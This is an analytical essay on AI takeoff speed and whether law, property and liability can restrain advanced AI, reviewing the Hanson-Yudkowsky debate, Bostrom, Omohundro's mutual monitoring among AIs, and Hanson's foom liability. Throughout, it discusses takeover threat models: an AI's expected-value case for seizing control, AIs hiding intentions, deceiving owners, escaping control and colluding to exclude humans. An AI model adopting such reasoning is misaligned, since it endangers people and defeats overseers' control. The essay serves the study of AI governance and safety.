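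An AI may not acquire all these skills at once. Another participant imagined a hedge fund that secretly develops an AI with superhuman ability at hacking, reading business documents and trading. Competitors would notice the fund's profits, and an investigation into insider trading would expose the AI. In this story ordinary law works during the takeoff, because the AI breaks it before learning how to influence politicians or resist attempts to switch it off. Hanson raised a similar doubt in 2008, when he asked whether a single measure of "smarts" could describe the abilities of very different AIs.

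### What would an indifferent AI choose?

Yudkowsky's fourth step concerns an AI that can already take control. In a comment on 29 November 2008, he valued sharing technology and trading at 10, and taking over the universe at 1,000, in units of whatever the AI wants. A day later, in "Singletons Rule OK", he called this "a straightforward decision-theoretic choice between payoff 10 and payoff 1,000". An AI that wanted only paperclips would use every available resource to make them, including the atoms in human bodies, and Yudkowsky did not see how anyone could reasonably deny it.

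The figures are illustrative, but they show how hard such an AI would be to deter. Suppose a failed attempt leaves it with nothing. If *p* is its chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile when:

1,000 × *p* > 10, which means *p* > 1%

The legal system would need at least a 99% chance of defeating the AI. If control were worth only 12, the AI would attempt it only with a chance of success above about 83%. Many people value wealth and power this way, since a comfortable life already gives them most of what they want. Bostrom thought a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage was more likely to form a singleton than a human group with the same advantage, partly because human leaders avoid large risks. A reader of Grace's summary gave the example of a gamble with even odds of world domination or destruction. The United States would probably have refused it, but an AI that wanted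 the resources of many galaxies might accept.

Yudkowsky's argument leaves some room for law because he was describing AIs that had not already entered into a treaty that somehow bound them. He mentioned that agreements enforced by source code inspection or continuous monitoring might avert the problem if the parties made them beforehand. A contract that an AI could break after its takeoff would not qualify, but one that changed what the AI was able or willing to do might. In that case, engineers would be shaping the AI itself as well as its surroundings.

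If no such treaty exists, Yudkowsky's conclusion follows. An AI with different goals could have the same power and be harmless. He expected that some possible AIs would refuse to kill people or interfere in their lives even if nothing prevented them. Property law would play no part in that refusal. His argument makes law moot as a restraint on the AI only after its takeoff. Until then, the law still applies to human developers, and it can affect who builds the AI and how carefully they choose its goals.

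### Bostrom on incentives

Bostrom considered integration directly in chapter 9 of *Superintelligence*. He divided ways of controlling a superintelligence into those that limit what it can do and those that shape what it wants. He put incentive methods in the first group. These methods place the AI in an environment where behaving well best serves its own goals.

Bostrom compared the AI to a charitable foundation endowed by a billionaire. The founder tries to control the foundation through its statutes and board. If that fails, the foundation still has reason to obey the law and treat its employees acceptably, because a state can fine it or close it down. Bostrom asked whether the need to get along with others could restrain a superintelligence in the same way. He answered that this depends on a balance of power, because legal and economic penalties can't restrain an agent with a decisive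 strategic advantage. He therefore considered social integration unreliable in any fast or moderate takeoff in which the winner takes everything. His moderate takeoff could last months or years, so the warning covers many scenarios much slower than Yudkowsky's.

Bostrom thought that even if the takeoff was not naturally slow, projects might create a balance of power by deliberately keeping pace with each other. That would take careful coordination among rivals, each of which could gain by cheating.

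He also objected that even when the balance holds, an AI that cannot take over still has some influence and will use it for its own goals. He compared relying on integration alone to endowing a foundation and letting a random word generator choose its mission. Humanity might survive, but it would waste much of what it could have achieved. Hanson would probably accept this loss, since he thought humans could live well on a small share of a vastly richer world. This part of their dispute, about how much of the future humans should try to keep, does not depend on takeoff speed.

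### Does safe design have to come first?

Sotala and Yampolskiy came to a similar conclusion before they could take Bostrom's book into account. Their survey began as a technical report in 2013 and appeared in a journal in December 2014. They wrote that integration proposals "require there to be a soft takeoff in order to work". They also left integration out of their list of the most promising responses to AGI risk, which includes regulation, confinement of AGIs and methods for teaching them human values.

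They also argued that the law would eventually need safe AGIs to enforce it, which would make integration a low priority even if everyone expected a soft takeoff. The right safe design could lead to a good outcome even in a hard takeoff, where integration fails, so safe design appears to be at least as good as integration in either kind of takeoff.

If integration can't work without safe AGIs, the difficulty of designing them doesn't affect the argument. Even a workable legal code that was easy to write would be useless without enforcers. But selfish AIs with property to protect might be able to enforce it, and so might AIs whose values are only partly safe.

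In an October 2007 talk at Stanford, transcribed by a participant in Grace's discussion, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed a large community of humans and AIs under a shared constitution. Humans would be too slow to monitor the AIs, but the AIs could monitor one another. Each would want to follow the law and would have an interest in stopping anyone who broke it. Omohundro stressed that thinking about such a system had only begun. The system would need some reliable motives, but each AI might have serious flaws as long as the others noticed and opposed the harm it tried to do.

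Suppose ten AIs observe a plan to rob humans, and each has an even chance of opposing it. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them objects is about 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance that a flaw in their shared training makes all ten ignore the plan, that chance rises to about 5.1%, and adding a thousand more AIs with the same flaw would not bring it below 5%. Imperfectly safe AIs can therefore be adequate enforcers if they fail in different ways and if those that object are strong enough to stop the rest. Engineers would still have to do safety research, but they could aim for a lower standard than a single AI with unlimited power would have to meet.

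Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves qualify the claim that a safe design would suffice. They warn that nearly all AGIs must be safe, or something must prevent the others from doing considerable harm. In a hard takeoff, a single safe AGI might prevent that harm by taking control first. In a soft takeoff with many developers, some may reject the safe design because it costs more or works less well. People would then need laws that made it compulsory, or safe AGIs strong enough to restrain the others. In this case, law and safe design depend on each other.

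If flawed AIs can enforce the law, the difficulty of safe design does matter, because the same effort might achieve more elsewhere. Let *s* be the chance that researchers find a safe design in time, *q* the chance of a soft takeoff, and *l* the chance that law protects humans in a soft takeoff without such a design. Assume, as Sotala and Yampolskiy hope, that a safe design would work at any speed. Then:

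Chance of a good outcome = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *q* × *l*

Suppose *s* is 10% and *l* is 20%, and that a given amount of work can raise either *s* by 1 percentage point or *l* by 10, because law is much easier to improve.

| Chance of a soft takeoff | Gain from work on safe design | Gain from work on law |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 points | 4.5 points |
| 11% | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 5% | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |

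With these invented figures, work on law achieves more if the chance of a soft takeoff is above about 11%. Someone who agreed with Salamon that slow scenarios were relatively few but not negligible could reasonably put that chance at 5% and do the other work first, or put it at 20% and start with law.

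## Did views on takeoff speed settle the disagreement of 2008 to 2014?

By that calculation, two people who gave a soft takeoff the same chance and agreed on how hard each kind of work was would start with the same remedy. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about both takeoff and remedy, and their forecasts explain much of why each man preferred his own remedy. But the forecasts never led them to agree, since neither man gave up his own, and part of the dispute would have remained even if one of them had.

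In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Their debate there began on 12 November with Hanson's story about a firm called UberTool and continued almost daily until mid-December, with guest posts by Miller and Shulman. For the first two weeks they argued mainly about what people could learn about AI from earlier leaps in growth. On 29 November Hanson turned to how people should behave if another leap was coming.

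### The quarrel over "total war"

In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson warned that people can turn a technological race into a total war just by expecting one, so he asked them not to talk about new technology as a total war. By his definition, a group in a total war never cooperates with its rivals, tolerates little dissent or luxury at home, and puts everything it has into growing and fighting. He added that governments had wasted a lot of money on technological races they thought they had to win.

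Yudkowsky objected that he would never have used such an inflammatory phrase. By a "winner-take-all" technology he meant one that tends to give a single party the option of taking control, which that party might decline or use gently. Hanson answered that when everything is at stake, it hardly matters whether the winner shoots the losers or lets them starve. He wrote that announcing a plan to build an AI that would take over the world "sounds to me like a declaration of total war".

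Yudkowsky then compared his own conduct with Hanson's definition. He said that he cooperated with the world whenever he shopped at a supermarket, that he was happy to allow both dissent and luxury, and that his project had "yet to stab a single person in the throat". Hanson replied that he did not want to argue about words. Someone who steps on an ant may not be trying very hard, he said, but the ant could still see it as total war. If that person made the intention to step on the ant plain, and badly underestimated what it could do in return, they might get hurt.

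Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about the phrase, because Hanson was applying it to something that his own definition did not cover. Hanson's practical warning is harder to dismiss. If no AI can easily take over the world, a project that promises a takeover may frighten a government or a rival into attacking it for no reason. If one AI can take over, people have cause for fear whatever the project says. So the harm done by such talk depends partly on whose forecast is right and partly on what rivals believe, since they might believe in a takeover that was never possible.

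Yudkowsky hoped to give rivals less to fear through a scheme he called coherent extrapolated volition. Programmers would have an AI work out what humanity would want after much more thought, and act on the wishes that people then had in common, instead of writing their own politics into it. Two projects with this plan could cooperate, unlike one building a libertarian AI and another building a social-democratic one. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky would still be choosing the AI's goals, even if indirectly, and that many people would see an attempt to impose that choice as an act of war. The scheme can calm rivals only if they trust the builders to carry it out. Shared law requires less trust, since each party keeps some power to defend itself if the others break their word.

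Yudkowsky thought that he and Hanson started from different views of the world, "which have nothing to do with the speed of an AI takeoff per se". He had spoken of a large jump in one project's capability, and Hanson had inferred a war from it.

### What did each man concede?

Yudkowsky liked to ask people for a "line of retreat", a plan for what they would do if they turned out to be wrong. He thought having one made it easier to consider that possibility honestly. In "Singletons Rule OK", posted on 30 November, he gave his own. If minds could not improve themselves quickly enough to take over, he would try for a constitutional order set up by uploads (software copies of human minds). He pictured a kind of operating system for civilisation, in which a majority vote controlled the "root account", which can override all others. In the comments he added that he would work on raising human intelligence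 and on kinds of AI that did not take off.

On the same day, in "Stuck In Throat", Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's position as he understood it. Most of the summary described the forecast that an AI would take off within a week, and that nobody could then contain it or infer its later goals from its earlier behaviour. The last paragraph concluded that if one cannot prevent everyone else from trying to build such an AI, "the only reasonable strategy" is to try to be first with a friendly one, whose goals its builders really know and have chosen with care. Hanson wrote that he did not disagree with that paragraph but had trouble with the ones before it.

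Yudkowsky pressed Hanson to say what he would do if the forecast came true. Hanson first said that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight to win, or failing that, to help those who most shared his values win. Yudkowsky compared this to a religious believer who, when asked how he would live if there were no God, says he would try to ignore the void in his heart. He asked for a better answer, even a single line about regulations to slow down AI. Hanson then answered that, given these assumptions, "I might well join your coalition". On 7 December, Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky should push ahead if he were sure, even though most people who thought he could succeed would see the plan as an act of war.

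In "Not Taking Over the World", on 15 December, Yudkowsky asked what Hanson would do with unlimited power. He argued that doing nothing would also be a choice, because it would leave every sick person sick. Hanson imagined a dozen people standing around a ring that would make whoever took it invincible. He would take it himself if they could not make a deal, somebody was about to grab it, and he expected to use it better than that person would. He would then think very carefully and ask for advice. Hanson approved of somebody planning for this case, but he objected that people who overestimated its likelihood would neglect more important cases. He said the same about global warming.

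These statements are better evidence than the fact that the man who expected a fast takeoff wanted Friendly AI and the man who expected a slow one wanted law. A person's training might produce both his forecast and his remedy. Here each man said what he would do if he accepted the other's forecast, and each moved away from his first choice. Still, it is easy to say what one would do in a hypothetical case, especially in a debate where both men wanted to show that they could reason calmly about being wrong.

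Both concessions were also narrower than they look. Hanson accepted a race only if nobody could stop the other projects. In "Wrapping Up", his post of 7 December, he noted that most people, including most AI researchers, did not share Yudkowsky's fears. He thought that if they did, governments would probably regulate AI as severely as nuclear weapons. The race he accepted therefore makes most sense if Yudkowsky's fears are correct but few people share them.

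Yudkowsky's fallback also relied on law, but Hanson wanted many independent parties to enforce the law on one another, while Yudkowsky wanted a central authority that could overrule any of them. He wanted copies of human minds to set it up, rather than AI systems with arbitrary goals. Such an authority would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

### A fast takeoff without a single winner

Hanson expected rapid change. In "Wrapping Up" he wrote that historical trends pointed to a transition some time in the next century, lasting several years, after which the world economy would grow a hundred to a thousand times faster. The next day he guessed that the new doubling time would be between a week and a month. Few legislatures could keep up with an economy that doubles every month, since it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

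Yudkowsky's argument also did not depend on everything happening in a week. In "What Core Argument?", on 10 December, Hanson took him to be predicting that an AI's capability would grow by a factor of more than 10^20 in about a week. Yudkowsky said that this didn't sound right. He expected an AI to take some years to reach a critical point, then to improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it had advanced nanotechnology, and to grow by further large factors only after that.

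On 11 December Yudkowsky added that a takeoff lasting two years "will still carry the weight of the argument". Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but not unheard of.

Yudkowsky still thought a shorter takeoff was likely, but his upper figure of two years is not far from Hanson's figure of several years. They disagreed more about how many parties would share in the growth. Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality", meaning whether one project could leave all others behind.

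Hanson had given his reasons for doubting this the day before, in "Shared AI Wins". Most new technologies appear in many designs and then converge on one, after which anyone who sticks with an unusual standard tends to lose out. AI developers who followed common standards could adopt each other's improvements, so the whole industry might grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. Even twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it only about a millionfold, and Hanson thought a lone project would need far more than that to take over the world.

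Proof that AIs share their progress would not have been enough to reassure Yudkowsky, because he also feared that AIs as a group would leave humans behind. He replied to Hanson that it was much easier to argue that AIs would keep up with one another than that humans would keep up with them. Unless the AIs valued people for their own sake, he argued, they could write slow, defenceless humans out of the legal system, and every AI would gain. Hanson answered that AIs would need institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that they could not easily destroy humans without endangering those institutions.

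They also disagreed about why people cooperate today. Yudkowsky thought that trade among humans relies on an evolved sense of honour. If everyone were truly selfish, he argued, the economy would collapse or require vastly more spending on policing. He asked readers to picture a failed state where police stop buses to collect bribes, and then one where they shoot the passengers and loot the bodies. Hanson replied that economists understand quite well how selfish creatures can cooperate. Such creatures might need somewhat more policing, he said, but a global economy could survive.

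Yudkowsky then explained that he had meant selfish humans, who cannot watch everyone that might betray them. An AI could monitor all its investments at once and read the source code of its advisers. He feared even a shared takeoff because AIs with these abilities would have "no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out". Filan raised much the same worry about Assadi's proposal in 2026. A slower takeoff gives people more time to prepare for this danger but does not remove it, because AIs that can inspect one another might still shut humans out after a century of gradual progress.

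Their statements about what to do under different forecasts can be put side by side.

| If this were true | Hanson's answer | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|---|
| One AI can quickly take over the world | Try to be first with a friendly AI, if nobody can stop the other projects | Build Friendly AI first |
| AIs improve very quickly, but together | Rely on shared law and property | Law will fail humans unless the AIs value them |
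| No mind can improve quickly enough to take over | Rely on shared law and property | Seek a constitution set up by uploads, with a central power to enforce it |

Hanson would have come close to accepting Yudkowsky's remedy if he had shared Yudkowsky's forecast. But sharing Hanson's forecast would have moved Yudkowsky only partway toward Hanson's remedy, especially if AI power grew as quickly as Hanson expected.

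### What kind of future did they want?

Yudkowsky's fallback gave a central authority the final say because he considered a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent", as he wrote in "Singletons Rule OK". He argued that if many agents could attack one another, they would spend enormous resources on defence and deterrence. Without central property rights over space, they would also race to seize whatever they could reach and use it up to get ahead. Eventually, most agents would do little except grab resources to send out more grabbers. Hanson had analysed such a race in a 1998 manuscript, "Burning the Cosmic Commons", though Yudkowsky noted that this did not mean Hanson approved of it.

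Yudkowsky worried even more about cruelty. He argued that any world that has succeeded in banning slavery or child abuse must have some way to stop agents from doing certain things with their computing power. He imagined a serial killer's descendant who owns a star-powered computer, runs a septillion (10^24) captive minds on it, and defends it against all rescuers. This example counts against integration at any takeoff speed, because a law that requires only that owners leave one another's property alone would protect the torturer.

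Readers argued in the comments on *Singletons Rule OK* about whether only a singleton could prevent the torture of minds. One proposed that a hundred concerned neighbours could threaten the torturer with giant lasers to make him stop. Yudkowsky asked how they would know about the torture, since it would not be visible from a distance. The reader answered that a healthy society could produce a verifiable account of roughly how its members used their resources. Another objected that punishing wrongdoers takes resources, so competition would favour agents that did not do it. The first reader replied that the punishers could keep some of what they seized.

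Such an arrangement could meet Yudkowsky's demand if the inspections worked. He asked for at least stable rules that hold everywhere, "if not a singleton", and many powers could in principle uphold such rules together. But they would have to inspect one another's computers, which goes well beyond enforcing contracts and punishing theft.

Hanson was less opposed to singletons than Yudkowsky supposed. He agreed that people might want one if they could choose the kind, but he was wary of the total war that creating it might require. Another reader feared the singleton itself, because whoever controlled it would have absolute power. This reader expected a tyrant to take over eventually, leaving little hope of freedom, and preferred rival powers even with "lots of incidental casualties". Yudkowsky replied that power corrupts humans because of tendencies that an AI need not have. One commenter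 also argued that people who are unsure about morality have a reason to favour a singleton, because it can dissolve itself if it turns out to be a mistake, whereas nobody can call back a wave of colonists.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how much the values of future minds could change before the future stopped being worth having. In "Two Visions Of Heritage", on 9 December, Hanson described history as useful innovations in bodies, minds and economies steadily accumulating, mostly through competition. He expected beliefs and values to keep changing as these innovations accumulated. He contrasted this with what he took to be Yudkowsky's vision, in which a few geniuses build "a God to rule us all". Yudkowsky replied that this did not represent his views "even poorly".

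Yudkowsky asked for an example of a change in values that Hanson could accept. Hanson suggested that software copies of people might be only mildly upset at dying when many other recent copies still lived, and said this didn't seem terrible to him. Yudkowsky also argued more generally that if almost no future agent shares a person's values, the future should contain very little that this person considers good. He asked what good Hanson expected to find there, and argued that if the answer was nothing, people should take almost any risk to prevent such a future. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be.

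That answers the charge that Hanson approved of the drift, but the remedy he recommended would do little to stop it. Someone who relies on property law alone has to accept a future in which most wealth serves goals that no human chose. Hanson could accept that more easily than Yudkowsky, and this made law look better to him whatever he thought about takeoff.

Hanson also thought a future society would refuse to enforce claims that gave most of its income to a few "ancients", his term for people who had lived on from earlier times. He thought it would probably still enforce limited rights, for example to land or sunlight, to keep the peace, and that even these would be enough for the ancients to live on. Yudkowsky asked how a poor majority of AIs would replace the old legal system, and what they would be thinking as they did so.

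If AIs can agree to cancel the large claims of one class of owners, Hanson needs to explain why they would leave small claims alone. The example of the ten AIs suggests that when humans own less, a smaller risk of general collapse is enough to deter the AIs from seizing it. Small claims may therefore survive a revolt that cancels large ones, but only if the AIs still fear that one seizure will lead to others.

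### From 2009 to 2014

By 8 December 2008, Yudkowsky had written that he, like Hanson, was "feeling burned on this conversation". Both had hoped for more, because they believed that rational people should not agree to disagree. A theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann shows that two perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs cannot keep disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge. Yudkowsky thought real people still disagree because each has to judge how much the other overrates his own reasoning. At that point, he wrote, the argument "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise".

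Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about who should judge their forecasts. Hanson thought the specialists who had spent decades testing models of economic growth were best placed to compare the two. Yudkowsky doubted he would trust them, because all their experience was with human economies. This made it hard to find past evidence that both men would accept.

"Prefer Law to Values" appeared in October 2009, but Hanson had already applied its main idea to software copies of people in "Wrapping Up" in 2008. There he also compared AI developers to owners of pit bulls and said developers should have to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm their creations did. Insurers who feared large claims would then insist on tests. Since Hanson already held both his forecast and his remedy in 2008, we cannot tell from the order of publication which led to the other.

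On 29 June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion, as Hanson remembered it, was that "intelligence-explosion first movers will soon dominate a larger fraction of the future world" than first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. The moderator said it had taken a whole debate to arrive at this statement. Yudkowsky spoke in favour and Hanson against, and Yudkowsky suggested calling the two sides "highly centralized" and "highly decentralized". Apart from the word "soon", the motion was about how widely power would be spread, and it did not mention law or Friendly AI.

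The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the whole exchange as a book in 2013, with a long summary by Sotala. He and Yampolskiy released a survey as a technical report that same year, in which they judged integration by whether it would work during a takeoff.

Hanson wrote that he had the same problem with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as with Yudkowsky's posts. He found it plausible that machines would eventually be better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and that the world economy might then grow much faster. But he could not accept that one project with a tiny share of the world's resources might improve software faster than everyone else put together. Everyone else would be trying to do the same, and a project that kept its improvements secret would lose the income from selling them. He compared the idea to a medieval blacksmith who forges "industry" by himself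 and orders the town to bow to it, when industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

Hanson praised Bostrom's account of the consequences of a sudden takeoff, but complained that Bostrom had assumed such a takeoff without arguing for it. This is a little harsh, since Bostrom did explain why an AI's own work might speed up its improvement after the crossover. But he said less about why other projects could not do the same, which was what Hanson wanted to know, so after six years their disagreement was still about locality.

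Hanson held to his view afterwards. According to AI Impacts' summary of a September 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he thought human-level AI was at least a century away and that progress was unlikely to be "lumpy" enough for it to arrive without much warning. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he expected the next great transition to take roughly a decade, which he thought was plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems with an AI's goals. He also remained tolerant of changing values. In a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he likened concerns about AI to concerns about letting in too many immigrants, or about giving the young too much freedom to question traditions.

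### Did other people's remedies follow their forecasts?

Hall and Bostrom fit the pattern well. Hall expected many AIs to improve together and recommended rules of property and reciprocity. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely and considered integration unreliable in a winner-take-all takeoff.

Miller fits too, though he thought Hanson and Yudkowsky might not be in conflict. As he read them, Hanson denied that one group would dominate once software copies of people existed, while Yudkowsky described the time around a later intelligence explosion. If the two events were far apart, both men could be right. Miller thought a large gap was likely, and in 2012 he hoped humanity could retire on its property.

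Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote the 2007 paper on teaching ethics to an AGI, tried to reconstruct the case for what he called the "Scary Idea" of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). One of its premises was that an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably undergo a hard takeoff. Goertzel did not accept the idea, and he complained that he had seen no clear argument for it. But he too, as a critic outside the debate, thought the argument for Friendly AI relied partly on assumptions about takeoff.

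Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, disagreed with Yudkowsky about speed. Answering a list of Yudkowsky's claims on Econlib (2016), he agreed that AIs might hide their real thoughts until they were nearly certain of victory, but he disagreed about rapid gains in capability and thought Hanson had won that debate. He did not take up Hanson's remedy in that reply. In *My Superintelligence Skepticism* he had agreed that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralised way, though he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. People who expect no sudden takeoff may conclude that no special remedy is needed.

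Shulman's argument does not fit the pattern. He reasoned that humans could keep their wealth in a world of software copies only if they could keep the copies obedient. But then a state with a lead could fill its computers with loyal copies, disarm other countries and create a singleton. This requires a lead and a willing government, but not an AI that redesigns itself in a week. The argument is weaker against Hanson's plan than it first appears, because Hanson relied on the copies' own interest in stable property, not on their obedience. It still shows how an ambitious government could end a balance of power that technology alone would not have ended.

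Other people clearly do not fit the pattern. Sotala and Yampolskiy recommended that safe design come first even in a soft takeoff. Christiano defended the view that takeoff would be gradual but spent his career on methods for making AI systems do what people want. Expecting slow change therefore made law and trade a possible answer, but it did not lead everyone to prefer them.

Profession may account for some of the difference. Hanson and Miller, who relied on property rights, were economists, while Christiano and Yudkowsky, who focused on how the AI itself would work, were AI researchers. Hall, a computer scientist who trusted trade, is an exception. In December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson's models treated AIs as black boxes, much like humans but cheaper, which he thought had "a distinctly economic zeitgeist". Hanson replied that economists usually hear the opposite complaint, that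 their models leave out too much of what makes people human.

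## Can integration work in a fast takeoff, and can it fail in a slow one?

Hanson recommended shared law for a world whose economy he expected to double within weeks, while Sotala and Yampolskiy thought integration could work only in a soft takeoff. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Sotala and Yampolskiy were ruling out a takeoff that one AGI or a small group wins, and Hanson expected fast growth without such a winner. His forecast is therefore a good test of whether integration needs slow growth or only an even spread of power.

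### Fast growth with many owners

Hanson set out the forecast in *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. By his estimates, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering. The farming population doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Hanson thought another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. His own ratios give somewhat longer times, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60).

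If the change were as gradual, relative to the speed of growth, as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign. It might then grow a millionfold over the next two years.

Hanson expected the jump to come from machines that could do most human mental work, probably software copies of human brains. Manufacturers could make such workers much faster than parents and schools can raise people. The cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing, and a growing economy would spend more on improving computers. None of this requires a machine smarter than people or a project far ahead of its rivals. Anyone who could buy the machines would share in the growth.

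Even if human wages fell too low to live on, people who owned land or businesses that built or supplied the machines would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy. Hanson doubted that robots would exterminate humans if they were well integrated into the economy. He pointed out that short and tall people trade with each other and marry, and nobody fears a war between them. Wars usually break out between nations or ethnic groups that live largely apart.

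Some of his other predictions make this less reassuring. He imagined billions of robots a few millimetres tall living in skyscrapers where the rents would exclude most humans, which sounds more like a separate nation than like neighbours. He also expected investors to copy only the most productive minds, so the robot world might consist of trillions of copies of a few people. If all the copies of each person shared a goal, there would be only a few independent powers among those trillions of workers.

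Fast growth doesn't by itself give the leader a dangerous advantage if rivals can copy quickly. If capability doubles every month but rivals copy each advance within a week, the leader is only about 1.2 times as capable as they are. AI systems could therefore restrain one another in a very fast economy, as long as their courts and police acted as fast as the systems themselves.

Human lawmakers would be too slow to revise the law during a fast takeoff. Hanson himself predicted that fast machine minds would take the key positions and that human committees and regulators would lose importance. Humans would have to trust the AI systems to revise the law, or settle its most important parts before the takeoff began.

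This makes early preparation more valuable. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that work start now on the rights of digital beings and on a legal framework for claims to resources in space. It also wants governments to remove obstacles to their own use of AI, and wants people to have AI tools for making deals and collective decisions before they urgently need them. A few years of such work could make up for some of the time lost to a fast takeoff, but the people drafting the rules would have to guess what the AI systems would be like.

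### Can developers bind the winner in advance?

A more ambitious plan is to write rules that still hold if one project wins outright. Suppose five AI companies each have an equal chance of winning everything. If they exchange shares until each owns a fifth of all five, none of them can lose everything, and each has less reason to neglect safety in order to win.

Such a contract is ordinary integration as long as courts can seize the winner's assets. After a fast local takeoff, no court could do that, so the other four companies would have to rely on safe design or on the goodwill of whoever controlled the winning AI. The exchange would also leave out everyone who owned no shares in the five companies.

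### Liability for foom

Hanson proposed another advance rule in his 2023 post *Foom Liability*. He still thought a sudden AI takeover unlikely, but wanted a policy that would help a lot if he was wrong and do little harm otherwise.

He reasoned that a complete foom requires many unusual things to happen together. An AI has to find a huge secret improvement, keep improving, change its values, hide its plans and escape its owners' control. For every complete foom, there should be many near misses in which the AI tries to hide its plans but fails, or breaks free but its skills are too narrow to do lasting damage. If courts heavily penalize near misses, owners will also take more care to avoid the full disaster.

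Hanson would hold AI owners strictly liable, as courts already do with people who use dynamite or keep tigers. Victims would not have to prove that the owner was careless. The owner would pay:

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

*D* is the damages and *H* is the harm to the victims. *M* is a fixed amount above zero, and *F* is a multiplier greater than 1. *N* is the number of Hanson's eight warning signs that contributed to the harm:

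- The AI was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people intentionally.
- Its owners monitored it negligently.
- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole other people's property.

Hanson left *M* and *F* open. With *M* at $10 million and *F* at 2, an accident that did $5 million of harm would cost the owner these amounts:

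| Warning signs that contributed | Damages |
|---|---|
| 0 | $15 million |
| 2 | $60 million |
| 5 | $480 million |
| 8 | $3.84 billion |

The damages depend heavily on *F*. If it were 3 instead of 2, the same accident with all eight signs would cost about $98 billion. Few companies could pay that, so Hanson would also require owners to carry insurance. Yudkowsky, who agreed with him on little else about this subject, replied that if governments enforced the scheme worldwide, "I could see it actually helping".

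Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog *Bayesian Investor*, examined the idea in a June 2023 post, also called *Foom Liability*. At first he thought it would amount to an almost total ban on AGI, but he came to see it as a modest improvement on any pause or ban that governments were likely to adopt. He wanted the most ambitious laboratories to insure against damage of roughly $10 billion to $100 billion. An insurer that might have to pay has a better reason to study the risk carefully than a politician or an industry committee.

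One reader objected that the law compensates people for harm, not risk, and that nobody can sue after human extinction. Another reader answered that Hanson's scheme covers smaller accidents that do real harm, such as an AI sending fraudulent emails because its owner failed to monitor it. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute, gives a similar reason for punishing small accidents severely. After a catastrophe, an award might bankrupt the company responsible, or the courts might no longer function. Courts therefore have to charge for the risk earlier, when a system does limited harm that could easily have been far worse.

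McCluskey guessed that liability would supply only about a tenth of the ideal incentive, because no company can pay for the worst outcomes. This did not trouble him much, since he was less afraid of laboratories that knowingly risked extinction than of overconfident ones that would still respond to the threat of a large bill. He was more worried about enforcement. Some countries might let flimsy insurers sell policies that would never pay out, so the scheme would need an international agreement. Assuming that governments reached one, he gave these probabilities:

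| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| A permanent ban on AGI, because insurers refuse to sell policies | 5% |
| A leaky ban, which gives safety researchers one to five more years | 55% |
| A delay of a year or two and more work on safety | 10% |
| Only a handful of large companies can buy insurance | 10% |
| Companies go ahead at full speed | 20% |

He estimated only a 5% chance of an important safety benefit, but he thought that was a lot given the size of the danger.

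Foom liability is a limited form of integration. Like Hanson's other proposals, it uses courts and prices instead of rules about an AI's values, but it acts on the human owners and only before a takeover. It also needs some time, because owners could learn from each judgment if near misses happened over ten years. If the first AI to escape control took over within a week, there would be no judgments, and only the cost of insurance could have made its owners more careful. Insurers would have had to set that price without any accidents to study. And if only a handful of companies could afford the policies, there would be fewer of the independent AI powers that the rest of Hanson's plan relies on.

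### A winner that keeps a constitution

A singleton, meaning a single dominant AI, could also choose to maintain shared law for people and weaker AI systems. It might protect property, run honest courts and otherwise leave everyone alone. Kokotajlo mentioned a human version, in which a project with a well-behaved AI declines to take over the world and helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

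Under a singleton, everyone else's daily life could look much as it would if AGI were integrated into human law and markets. But nobody could enforce a legal claim against the singleton, so people's rights would last only as long as it wanted to protect them. Such a singleton would be a form of Friendly AI whose main goal is to uphold a legal order. Engineers might find a constitution easier to specify than everything humans value, but Miller warns that judges need common sense, and that matters even more when nobody can overrule the judge.

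### Can one project win slowly?

Integration might fail even in a slow takeoff. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo assumed for the sake of argument that Christiano was right and that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

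Kokotajlo compared the military strength of states using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. He thought Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the world of 1910. One warship of a new type could often have sunk a fleet of the previous type. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If history ran 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years would be enough to do the same.

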